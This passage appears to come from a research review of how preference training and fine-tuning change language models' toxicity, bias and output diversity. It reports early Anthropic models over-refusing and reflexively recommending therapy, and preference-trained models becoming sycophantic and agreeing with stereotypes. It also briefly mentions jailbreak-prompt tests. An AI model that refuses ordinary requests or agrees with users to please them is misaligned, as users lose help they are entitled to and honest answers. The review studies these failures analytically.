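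These results reflect the judgement of about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI also hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, and its members agreed with one another on 77% of comparisons, compared with 73% in the first group. The results therefore don't depend on the tastes of the original contractors. But both groups came through the same hiring platforms, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the public would prefer.

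### Separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness

Anthropic trained a model directly for harmlessness in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers produced two datasets by chatting with a model and choosing between two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which training then treated as the rejected one. "Harmful" covered both toxic language and help with crimes such as bank robbery, so the results don't isolate offensive text.

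Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted sharply. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance (50%) at predicting workers' choices in the harmlessness data, and the reverse was also true. Each model must therefore have learned a rule that was systematically wrong for the other dataset. For example, a reward model that has only seen requests like one for an insulting poem about a neighbour's religion, where a refusal is the less harmful reply, could score well by favouring refusals everywhere. That rule would fail when a user asks for help with a cover letter, because a refusal would be useless.

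Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, and larger models handled the mixture better. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

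Among the language models trained with these rewards, workers found it far easier to provoke harmful replies from those trained for helpfulness alone than from those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training for helpfulness was therefore not enough to make the models harmless. This agrees with the InstructGPT results, where training that favoured helpfulness left default toxicity unchanged.

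Bai and colleagues also asked models to finish sentences about people of various races and religions. After RLHF, the completions were more positive about every group, but it was hard to tell whether the differences between groups had changed. The sentiment classifier was also unreliable. It gave a score near zero to a sentence that described an atheist as sceptical of religious dogma and keen to derive ethics from reason and observation, although many atheists would consider that description positive.

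Gender bias was hard to measure because the trained models were less than a tenth as likely as base models to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. On a reworded test that avoided this problem, their biases closely tracked those of the underlying base models. The large trained models resembled a base model sampled at a lower temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable words. RLHF seems to have sharpened existing associations, which is again closer to narrowing the models' output than to correcting their bias.

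The most useful finding for the question of variety is that, early in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They would recommend therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they trace the problem to how they had collected the data. Because workers always chose the more harmful reply, conversations became increasingly harmful, and the data contained few examples of a good answer to a nasty request. The reward model therefore learned which replies to avoid but little about how to respond well. Replying "I can't answer that" was enough for a very good score, and it was much easier to learn than giving a thoughtful answer.

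The KL penalty could not have prevented this. Its weight β was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that scores 0.1 points higher is preferred about 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in RLHF. For later work, they recommended having workers choose the best reply to a hostile request, so that a model could learn to be a "hostage negotiator" that explains what is wrong with the request and perhaps talks the user out of it. The episode is good evidence that training against harm can itself make replies more alike. It also suggests that much of this effect came from the particular way they collected comparisons, which a developer can change.

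### Llama 2's safety training

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) presents a family of openly released models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including chat versions. Meta put much more effort into safety than OpenAI had for InstructGPT. As *Optimus* (2025) summarises the process, it had three parts:

- SFT included prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, paired with safe replies.
- RLHF used a separate reward model for safety.
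- The model generated replies with a safety instruction in front of the prompt, then learned to give the same replies without the instruction. Meta calls this safety context distillation.

OpenAI found that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when instructed to be respectful. Context distillation addresses this weakness by training a model to behave as if such an instruction were always in its prompt.

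According to *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), Meta reported that after this training, none of the chat models' outputs were toxic on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. But Meta had chosen this benchmark itself, and developers' results on benchmarks they choose tend to be flattering. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) tested several chat models on a different set of prompts, designed to elicit toxic replies. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had the lowest overall toxicity score, at 17.9. The two tests use different measures, so their scores can't be compared directly, but they do show that a perfect score on one set of prompts doesn't carry over to another.

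These results are for finished models, so we can't tell from them which of the three measures reduced offensive output the most. Much of the improvement may have come from imitating safe replies, and preference training may have added little.

### Training on general preferences

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a controlled experiment that separates the stages of training. It used four base models: Llama-7B and three from the open Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first went through SFT on the preferred replies in about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One copy of each then went through RLHF and another through DPO, using the same comparisons.

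To measure toxicity, the researchers used about 1,200 of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that most easily elicit toxic text, and another 1,200 non-toxic ones. Each model wrote five continuations per prompt, and the researchers took the highest Perspective score among the five, then averaged these scores across prompts. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell slightly after RLHF or DPO. The net change was negligible, varied between models and was probably within the margin of error. The pattern was the same for both sets of prompts, and whether the models were instructed in the system prompt to write moral or disrespectful text.

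The models became much more biased after training. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 demographic groups, such as a claim that members of some race are drug addicts. Before training, the models agreed with less than 40% of the statements. After RLHF or DPO, they agreed with more than 80%, and most of the increase came from SFT. The training was therefore strong enough to change the models' behaviour, so weak training can't be the whole explanation for the flat toxicity scores.

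It may seem odd that data partly intended to make a model harmless had these effects. For toxicity, the replies themselves supply an explanation:

| Replies in the training data | Average toxicity score | Share scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.13 | 5.7% |
| Rejected | 0.18 | 8.6% |

A preferred reply only has to be better than one alternative, so when a worker has provoked a model into two insulting replies, the milder insult counts as preferred and SFT teaches the model to imitate it. RLHF and DPO compare the two replies, so they teach the model to favor the milder one, but the effect is weak. At least 86% of the pairs contain no reply that scores above 0.5, and these can teach the model little about toxicity. Toxic replies are also sometimes preferred. If no pair contained two of them, the figures in the table would mean that a toxic reply won 40% of the time. If some pairs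 did contain two, toxic replies won less than 40% of the time against non-toxic ones, but there were also fewer pairs that compared the two kinds.

The increase in bias probably has a different cause. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that helpfulness data rewards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In the data Anthropic had collected before its last round of training, helpfulness comparisons outnumber the others by about two to one. A model may well learn from this that agreement is usually rewarded, and so agree when a user presents a stereotype and asks it to.

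Machine ethics, the one area they describe as improved, may have improved less than their results suggest. When they asked models whether each of 983 immoral actions was wrong, the share of incorrect answers fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after RLHF and to 40.3% after DPO. The correct answer was yes for every action, whereas in the bias test yes was always incorrect. A model that had only become more likely to say yes would therefore appear more ethical on the first test and more prejudiced on the second. Including some innocent actions would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

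The models' text also became more predictable. The researchers calculated the perplexity of each model's own continuations, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. In Llama-7B it fell from 6.38 before training to 6.10 after SFT, and then to 5.72 after RLHF or 5.94 after DPO. The three Pythia models showed the same trend. The declines are modest, and perplexity measures predictability rather than variety of ideas. Still, the models lost some variety while their toxicity stayed about the same, so a drop in offensive output can't explain the loss.

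### What changes inside the network

When the comparisons do target toxicity, preference training works much better. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used the medium-sized version of GPT-2, with 355 million parameters. They took sentences from Wikipedia as prompts and generated two continuations for each, an ordinary one, which always counted as preferred, and one steered towards toxicity. Further training with DPO stopped helping after about 6,000 of these pairs. On 1,199 of the most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. General language ability declined only slightly, with perplexity on Wikipedia text rising from 21.7 to 23.3.

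Lee and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the model. Each of GPT-2's 24 layers contains 4,096 of the neurons they studied. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the running representation from which the model predicts the next token. Some of these vectors make particular words more probable. To find the toxic ones, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, with 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest in direction to the classifier's. Several of these neurons promote swear words, and others promote milder terms of contempt such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

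DPO barely changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means the same direction. But the toxic neurons became less active. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers together shifted the model's running representation away from the states that activate the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is why DPO spread the change across many small adjustments.

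Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, showed that this account is incomplete. They repeated the training on GPT-2 and three newer models. Then, in each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. This should have reproduced most of the improvement if quieter toxic neurons were its main cause, but it did not.

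| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop reproduced by the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

(These scores come from Detoxify, a different classifier, so the GPT-2 figures differ from those of Lee and colleagues.)

Most of the reduction came from small shifts across the whole network. Neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity became less active, and neurons whose vectors point away from it became more active. Yang and colleagues divided these neurons into four groups, by which way their vectors point and whether their activity was positive or negative before training. Setting the neurons in all four groups to their post-DPO activity reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly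 as much as DPO did in Llama and Gemma.

The success of the four groups is not very surprising, because together they include every neuron whose contribution moved away from toxicity during training and leave out the 42% to 48% whose contribution moved towards it. The result is convincing evidence that the change is spread across many neurons, but the groups mostly sort neurons by sign. The analysis also treats toxicity as a single direction in the network. When Yang and colleagues allowed for several directions in GPT-2, they found that many neurons were toxic along one direction and the reverse along another.

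Preference training therefore leaves most of the model's capacity for offensive text in place, and the suppressed behaviour can return. Training could also easily affect the variety of harmless text, because it shifts hundreds of thousands of neurons rather than a small set specific to toxicity. Both studies checked that general language quality held up, but a model could pass those checks and still write satire or dialect less readily than before.

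### Toxic text in pretraining

How cleanly training can suppress toxicity may depend on the base model's pretraining text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that filtering toxic pages out of that text can make the model harder to detoxify later. Developers often filter out such pages on the reasonable assumption that a model trained on less abuse will write less of it.

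Their argument is based on how networks store concepts. A network has more concepts to represent than dimensions, so different concepts must share directions. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's. Entanglement ranges from 0, when the concept's direction is entirely separate from the others, to 1, when it coincides with another. In a toy network with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell sharply as they added examples of it.

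If toxicity is rare in the training text, the direction that represents it inside the model may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity will push it away from them too. Li, Chen and colleagues were worried about damage to general ability, but the same reasoning would apply to harmless variety. A network that had never learned to distinguish abuse from swearing or sharp satire could not suppress abuse without suppressing those as well.

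To test the idea on a language model, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Every version read the same 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, in amounts from nothing up to 25% of the total. They trained each version twice from different random starting points. The toxicity scores below, from 0 to 100, are for 3,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen:

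| Test and pretraining text | Base model | With SFT | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, clean text only | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 10% from 4chan | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| ToxiGen, clean text only | 41.4 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| ToxiGen, 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 |

Pretraining on 4chan posts made the base model more toxic, but after DPO that model was much less toxic than the one with clean pretraining. DPO used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and left toxicity almost unchanged in the model with clean pretraining, which matches the result of Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju. The sharp drop in the 4chan model's toxicity suggests that training on general preferences can reduce toxicity if the model already represents toxicity distinctly enough for the training to act on it.

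Li, Chen and colleagues found some direct support for this explanation. Classifiers applied to the model's internal state detected toxic text more accurately when the pretraining data had included 4chan. The model also responded better to activation steering, which shifts the internal state away from toxicity while the model writes. With weak steering, the ToxiGen score fell to 16.3 in the model trained with 10% 4chan text and only to 36.3 in the model trained without it. Their loss on ordinary web text, a measure of prediction error, was almost the same at 2.65 and 2.63. Strong steering cut the first model's score to 2.6 but raised its loss to 3.23, which means it predicted ordinary text considerably worse.

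The benefit for steering peaked at 10% 4chan posts, and DPO also worked less well at 20% than at 10% or 15%. Because the amount of clean text stayed fixed, the models with 4chan posts were trained on more text overall, and much of the added text was informal and argumentative as well as abusive. A comparison using extra posts from a civil forum would show whether the abuse itself made the difference. The finding is a good reason to test whether filtering helps rather than assume it does, but a single model of this size is too little evidence for adding hate speech to a commercial model's training data.

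### From small and old models to current ones

The controlled experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistants were much larger but date from 2022. Leading models in 2026 are far more capable and go through more stages of training, so the effects measured here may be much larger or smaller in them.

Findings from small or older models may not hold for larger or newer ones. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests and large ones better, and they warn that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions. In the neuron studies, toxic neurons reproduced 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, so an explanation based on the older model would have been badly misleading about the newer one.

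Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju expect their results to hold for larger models because larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. But their models also learned from a single public dataset, while developers such as Meta added data and a reward model specifically for safety. Their experiment is therefore a better guide to the effects of training an open model on general preferences than to the effects of training inside a large company.

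How far preference training reduces offensive output should depend on the comparisons used, whatever the model's size, because this dependence comes from the training objective. Rewarding general quality won't reliably reduce abusive text. Penalising harm without also rewarding good answers to difficult requests risks teaching the model to give them all the same cautious reply, although larger reward models seem better at avoiding this.

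*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used Perspective to score the toxicity of many recent chat models' replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around safety training. Most models scored fairly low, with no substantial difference between open and proprietary ones. This suggests that methods for suppressing toxic language are now widely available. But a stock refusal and a thoughtful answer to a hostile question both get low toxicity scores, so the comparison can't show which one users are getting.

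## Training experiments: how much diversity is lost, and at which stage

Toxicity scores don't measure how much variety a model loses in training. Experiments that measured it directly found losses ranging from almost none to about two thirds. Preference training caused most of the loss in some experiments, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did in others. Differences in the training data probably explain much of this disagreement. A model that learns to imitate a narrow set of replies loses variety during SFT, which leaves little for preference training to remove.

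### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

The first careful comparison came from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They taught LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, and compared three methods:

- SFT on about 120,000 posts with their summaries.
- RLHF, starting from the SFT model, with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries.
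- Best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. This uses the reward model without any reinforcement learning.

To measure how much a model's outputs vary for the same prompt, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. The same happened with OPT, another family of base models, which they trained in five sizes. The table gives the scores for the smallest and largest.

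| Diversity measure | SFT, 125 million parameters | RLHF, 125 million | SFT, 6.7 billion | RLHF, 6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, same post | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Meaning, same post | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Wording, different posts | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning, different posts | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

(Wording is the share of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length. Meaning is the average distance between embeddings.)

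When the largest OPT model trained with RLHF summarized the same post 16 times, the summaries were nearly identical, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's. In LLaMA, RLHF slightly reduced variety across posts. Kirk and colleagues present this as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's outputs more similar even when the prompts differ. The OPT results support that claim less well, because the difference between the RLHF and SFT models disappeared at the largest size. The near-identical summaries of a single post may not matter much, because most users want only one good summary.

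Best-of-16 helps separate the reward model's preferences from the effects of reinforcement learning, because it uses the same reward model to choose among the SFT model's outputs without further training. Across posts, LLaMA's best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the SFT model's, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain the drop in diversity under RLHF.

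When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty coefficient β, the summaries got worse and summaries of the same post became more alike. According to the formula for the optimum, a larger β should instead keep the model closer to the SFT model and so preserve more of its variety. Kirk and colleagues added the penalty to the reward, as in the original RLHF recipe, so the faulty penalty estimates that Shah and colleagues describe probably did not cause this result.

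Kirk and colleagues also tested models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures missed a difference, because the measures suit replies of about one sentence and RLHF models tend to write longer ones. The SFT model may also have had little variety left for RLHF to remove, since it had learned from the replies of a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

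RLHF also had an advantage over SFT in handling unfamiliar requests. When GPT-4 judged the replies, the RLHF models did better than the SFT models at summarising news articles after training on Reddit posts, and at following multi-step instructions after training on simpler ones. Compared with its performance on familiar requests, RLHF dropped less than SFT on the multi-step instructions and about as much on the news articles. A small check with human labellers raises some doubt about the news result. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to a reference summary 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, but people preferred each of them 30% of the time. The 25 articles are too few to settle the matter, and the evidence from multi-step instructions is better. If that evidence holds, a developer who stops at SFT to preserve variety will get a model that handles unfamiliar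 requests less well.

### Losses before preference training

Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the base model's diversity, so their experiment can't show how much of it SFT removed. Others had already suspected that SFT reduces diversity. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, reports that extreme confidence in a few outputs was a worse problem in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was trained with SFT, than in its text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. It also reports that in some cases RLHF models were less certain of their outputs than base models. But these commercial models could differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one training stage.

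O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, followed a series of models through each training stage in a controlled setup. They distinguish the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its complete outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. One kind of variety can be high while the other is low. A model may assign similar probabilities to "glad" and "happy" at a dozen points and still tell the same joke every time. Another may spread its probability across several options only for the first word, then tell a different joke depending on which word it picks. The stage that reduces variety most may therefore depend on which kind one measures, even within a single model.

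The stage at which diversity is lost also seems to depend on the task. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues attribute losses in creative tasks to the reward stage. For reasoning problems, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) attributes the loss to SFT. SFT made models more likely to solve a problem on the first try but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries, because they converged on a single line of reasoning. Reinforcement learning did not reverse this. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also finds that SFT often makes outputs converge in meaning, and that the problem gets worse as models get larger.

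### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues asked whether differences in training data could explain this disagreement. They used Olmo 3 because its developers have released the model as it stood after each stage. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested topics. Each version gave 16 replies per prompt. The versions come from three lines of training:

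- The reasoning line began with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) followed.
- The instruction line started from the reasoning line's SFT model. It went through SFT again, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources that included several GPT models, and then through DPO and RLVR.
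- The third line applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

The table shows how the average distance between embeddings changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
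| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Only the DPO column measures preference training, because the reinforcement learning stage in the first two lines used automatic checks of the answers. DPO removed 4 points of diversity in one line and 23 in the other. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasoning model having already lost most of its variety. The preferred and rejected replies were both close to what it would have written anyway, so DPO had little to change.

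The 38% loss for SFT in the instruction line is measured against the base model. This line started from a model that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, so its own SFT stage raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. SFT therefore reduced diversity with one dataset and partly restored it with another. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the second dataset's wider range of sources. Schaffelder and Gatt offer some support in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, where they found that fine-tuning on text from several models, rather than one, can reduce the loss of diversity. In Olmo 3, however, the two datasets also differed in their tasks and format, so the number of sources may not be the whole explanation.

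Preference training could also have contributed indirectly to the large losses at SFT, because the models that wrote the SFT data had gone through reinforcement learning or preference training. If that training had made them repetitive, Olmo 3 would have learned the repetitiveness by imitation, and it would show up in the SFT column. Testing this would require repeating the SFT stage with replies written by people or by base models.

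The models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they also improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of grade-school maths problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, rated their stories no better than the base model's. Much of their diversity may have survived because the training changed them so little. The type of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

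Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning model gave similar answers because it reasoned first, by making it answer directly. Accuracy fell sharply on the harder tasks, but diversity hardly changed. They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that changes made when the model is used cannot repair it by themselves. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only one such change, and Zhang and colleagues recovered much of another model's lost diversity just by asking for a list of replies with probabilities.

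### Similar stories in different words

The base model's output varied most when it wrote stories, with an effective number of 6.9 different stories out of 16. Both full lines of training reduced that number to about 2.6, although the reasoning model's wording became more varied.

Two stories can tell the same plot in different words, just as the two replies about the street closure worded their yes differently. A one-sentence summary leaves much less room for paraphrase than a long story does, which may be why the summaries in Kirk and colleagues' study lost variety in wording as well as meaning.

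The base model probably scores low for wording because it repeats itself. Base models tend to repeat phrases, especially when researchers sample mostly their more probable words, as Karouzos and colleagues did. Repetition lowers the share of distinct word sequences even if no two stories have anything in common. Training that stops this repetition will raise the wording score even as the plots become more alike.

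The loss of diversity is visible only across several stories, whether one person reads them all or many people each ask for one. Someone who reads a single story will probably be pleased with it, since the judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

### Contested topics and wrong answers

Some of the reasoning line's steepest losses were on questions where people disagree or are often mistaken. Diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, and by 79% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues found that models sometimes converged on the misconception, though converging on the truth would be welcome. Every model did worse on TruthfulQA when judged by the most common of its 16 answers to each question than when judged by a single answer.

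The fall in diversity on PRISM is more worrying, because a model that has learned from two teachers may present their view of a contested topic as the only one. But the measure does not record which positions the replies take, and the finished reasoning model still contradicted itself from one reply to the next. Some of the lost variety may have been rambling or irrelevant text, since the judge preferred both finished models' replies to the base model's more than 80% of the time. The result also covers only what a model writes by default, and the model may still be able to give another view when a user asks for one.

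For six tasks with answers that a program can check, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of errors from the loss of good answers. They measured diversity among all 16 replies, then among only the correct ones. If a model had become less varied just because it made fewer mistakes, its correct replies would be as varied as before. The share of the lost diversity that remained when they counted only correct replies was:

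| Task | Share of the loss found among correct replies |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions, such as format rules | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57% to 64% |
| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 38% |
| Another set of Python problems (HumanEval) | under 10% |

On the last task, nearly all of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On checkable instructions, most of it was variety among replies that followed the instructions. A single figure for lost diversity, such as 62%, therefore combines the loss of wrong answers, which is an improvement, with the loss of acceptable ones, in proportions that vary by task.

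Stories and replies on contested topics can't be split this way, because no program can decide which of them should have been lost. Karouzos and colleagues also didn't measure variety among harmless replies alone, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 78% was abuse.

### Flatter fiction

Stories can also become more alike in how they unfold. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, took the openings of published stories and compared what people had written next with what a model wrote. The stories came from three collections:

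- 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, published between 1945 and 2019.
- 230 stories that 28 recruited writers had produced from prompts in workshops.
- 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

They cut each story at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through. Four versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model (the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR) then wrote five continuations from each point.

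One measure of how unevenly a story changes subject is the standard deviation of the distances in meaning between consecutive sentences, divided by their mean. A passage with distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5 scores 0.87 because most of the change comes in one jump, while a passage that covers the same total distance in four equal steps scores 0. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's continuations scored 8.0% lower than the human ones. The gap grew to 15.1% after SFT and 22.2% after DPO, and was still 22.2% after RLVR. More than a third of the final gap was therefore present before any of this training.

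Li, Zhu and colleagues also used a classifier to label the main emotion in each sentence. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Share of sentences | Human | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

Training overcorrected the base model's excess of conflict, which went from 27 percentage points above the human level to 12.5 below it. That was still closer to the human level, and surprise or curiosity also ended up closer. Neutral sentences were about equally far off in both models. These percentages don't support the paper's claim that training moved all three further from the human level.

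The overcorrection towards calmer fiction was also much weaker in other models. In human continuations of *New Yorker* stories, about 41% of sentences involve conflict, surprise or curiosity. In Olmo's continuations, training lowered the share to about 20%. In those from versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, training lowered it from 55–68% to 33–39%, fairly close to the human level.

Conflict is relevant to offensiveness because arguments in fiction often contain insults, threats and bigotry, which a toxicity classifier may flag even when a villain says them. If annotators consistently mark down hostile language in ordinary conversation, a model may learn to avoid hostile characters too, even if no annotator objected to such a character in a story. The emotional changes only partly fit this explanation. Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT, so training didn't mute every emotion,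 but surprise and curiosity also declined, although they are rarely offensive.

Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as annotators preferring conventional stories or the SFT data containing too much practical prose. They neither examined the training data in detail nor varied it, so they can identify the stage at which the fiction changed but not which data caused the change. No readers took part, so the study also doesn't show whether people find the results dull.

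DPO seems to have reduced variety in style more than SFT did. The five continuations of the same opening kept 83% of the base model's variation in style after SFT, but only about 40% after DPO and RLVR. The SFT figure is less certain because the base model received only the story's opening, while the later versions also received an instruction. That instruction was the same for all the later versions, so it can't explain the larger drop after SFT. Training also removed most of the differences in style between continuations of prompts from different collections. Human *New Yorker* stories differ sharply in style from the other two collections, but the trained model continued all three in almost the same style.

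*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) reports that stories converge in their emotional arcs and types of opening even when developers use training techniques designed to preserve diversity. A method that protects variety on the usual measures may therefore not prevent this convergence.

### Variety among usable replies

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that only variety among good replies has much practical value, because a model that wrote random words would score very well on most diversity measures. They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

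The main test uses 108 programming tasks that describe the input but leave open what the program should do with it. A program counts as valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns a result. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same results, even if their code differs. Comparing results avoids the need for embeddings, which may be unreliable on text from language models.

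Preference-trained models produced more distinct usable outputs than SFT or base models, even though they often scored lower on ordinary diversity measures. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and all 20 do different things, while a preference-trained model writes 100 programs, of which 80 run and do 40 different things between them. The trained model repeats itself more among its working programs, but it produces twice as many different ones. Shypula and colleagues found that, for code, valid programs became more alike after preference training, but total variety increased because many more programs were valid.

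The paper's formula for comparing pairs of programs treats a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program every time would score 0, but it would score about 0.5 if half of its attempts were broken. This could inflate the scores of models that fail fairly often, so the size of the advantage for code is uncertain.

The formula for stories doesn't have this problem, because it multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of both. Preference-trained models also scored higher on 100 story prompts, and their wording was more varied, as it was in Olmo 3. But GPT-4.1 mini rated both quality and similarity. If a judge model rates a story lower for being in dialect or having a foul-mouthed narrator, the absence of such stories will barely reduce the score.

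Shypula and colleagues also left out prompts that might lead to sensitive or inappropriate stories. This was sensible for a general test, but it excludes the stories where avoiding offence is most likely to restrict what a model writes. Their results are good evidence against the view that preference training makes models less useful for brainstorming in general, but much weaker evidence about satire, crime fiction or a novel about racism.

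### Supervised fine-tuning can restore variety

More variety isn't always better, so it helps to have a target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) uses human answers, comparing how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match. If people split evenly over a yes-or-no question, two of them will agree half the time. If a model's answer is yes 90% of the time, two of its answers will agree 82% of the time, and the ratio of 82% to 50% is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and below 1 means more varied.

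The researchers tested four chat models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on questions from three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Before further training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on somewhat more than 3,000 human answers, the typical ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of 1. Training on fewer answers could increase the ratio. For the model that had started closest to human variety, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before falling again with more data.

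In a second test, the models wrote solutions to programming problems. Two models' solutions were more varied than those of human programmers and two models' were less varied, and SFT on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level. SFT therefore does not inherently reduce variety. It made Olmo 3 narrower when the data came from two models, but these chat models became more varied after SFT on survey answers from thousands of people. They had kept the ability to give varied answers after their original training, at least on surveys.

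But choosing an option from a list is much easier than writing varied essays or stories, and few tasks come with thousands of human replies to imitate. A model that matches human variety will also reproduce any abuse in the human replies, so developers would have to filter the replies first to avoid this. If the filter mistakes dialect for abuse, the model won't learn the dialect.

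## Training experiments: whether models can still express other viewpoints

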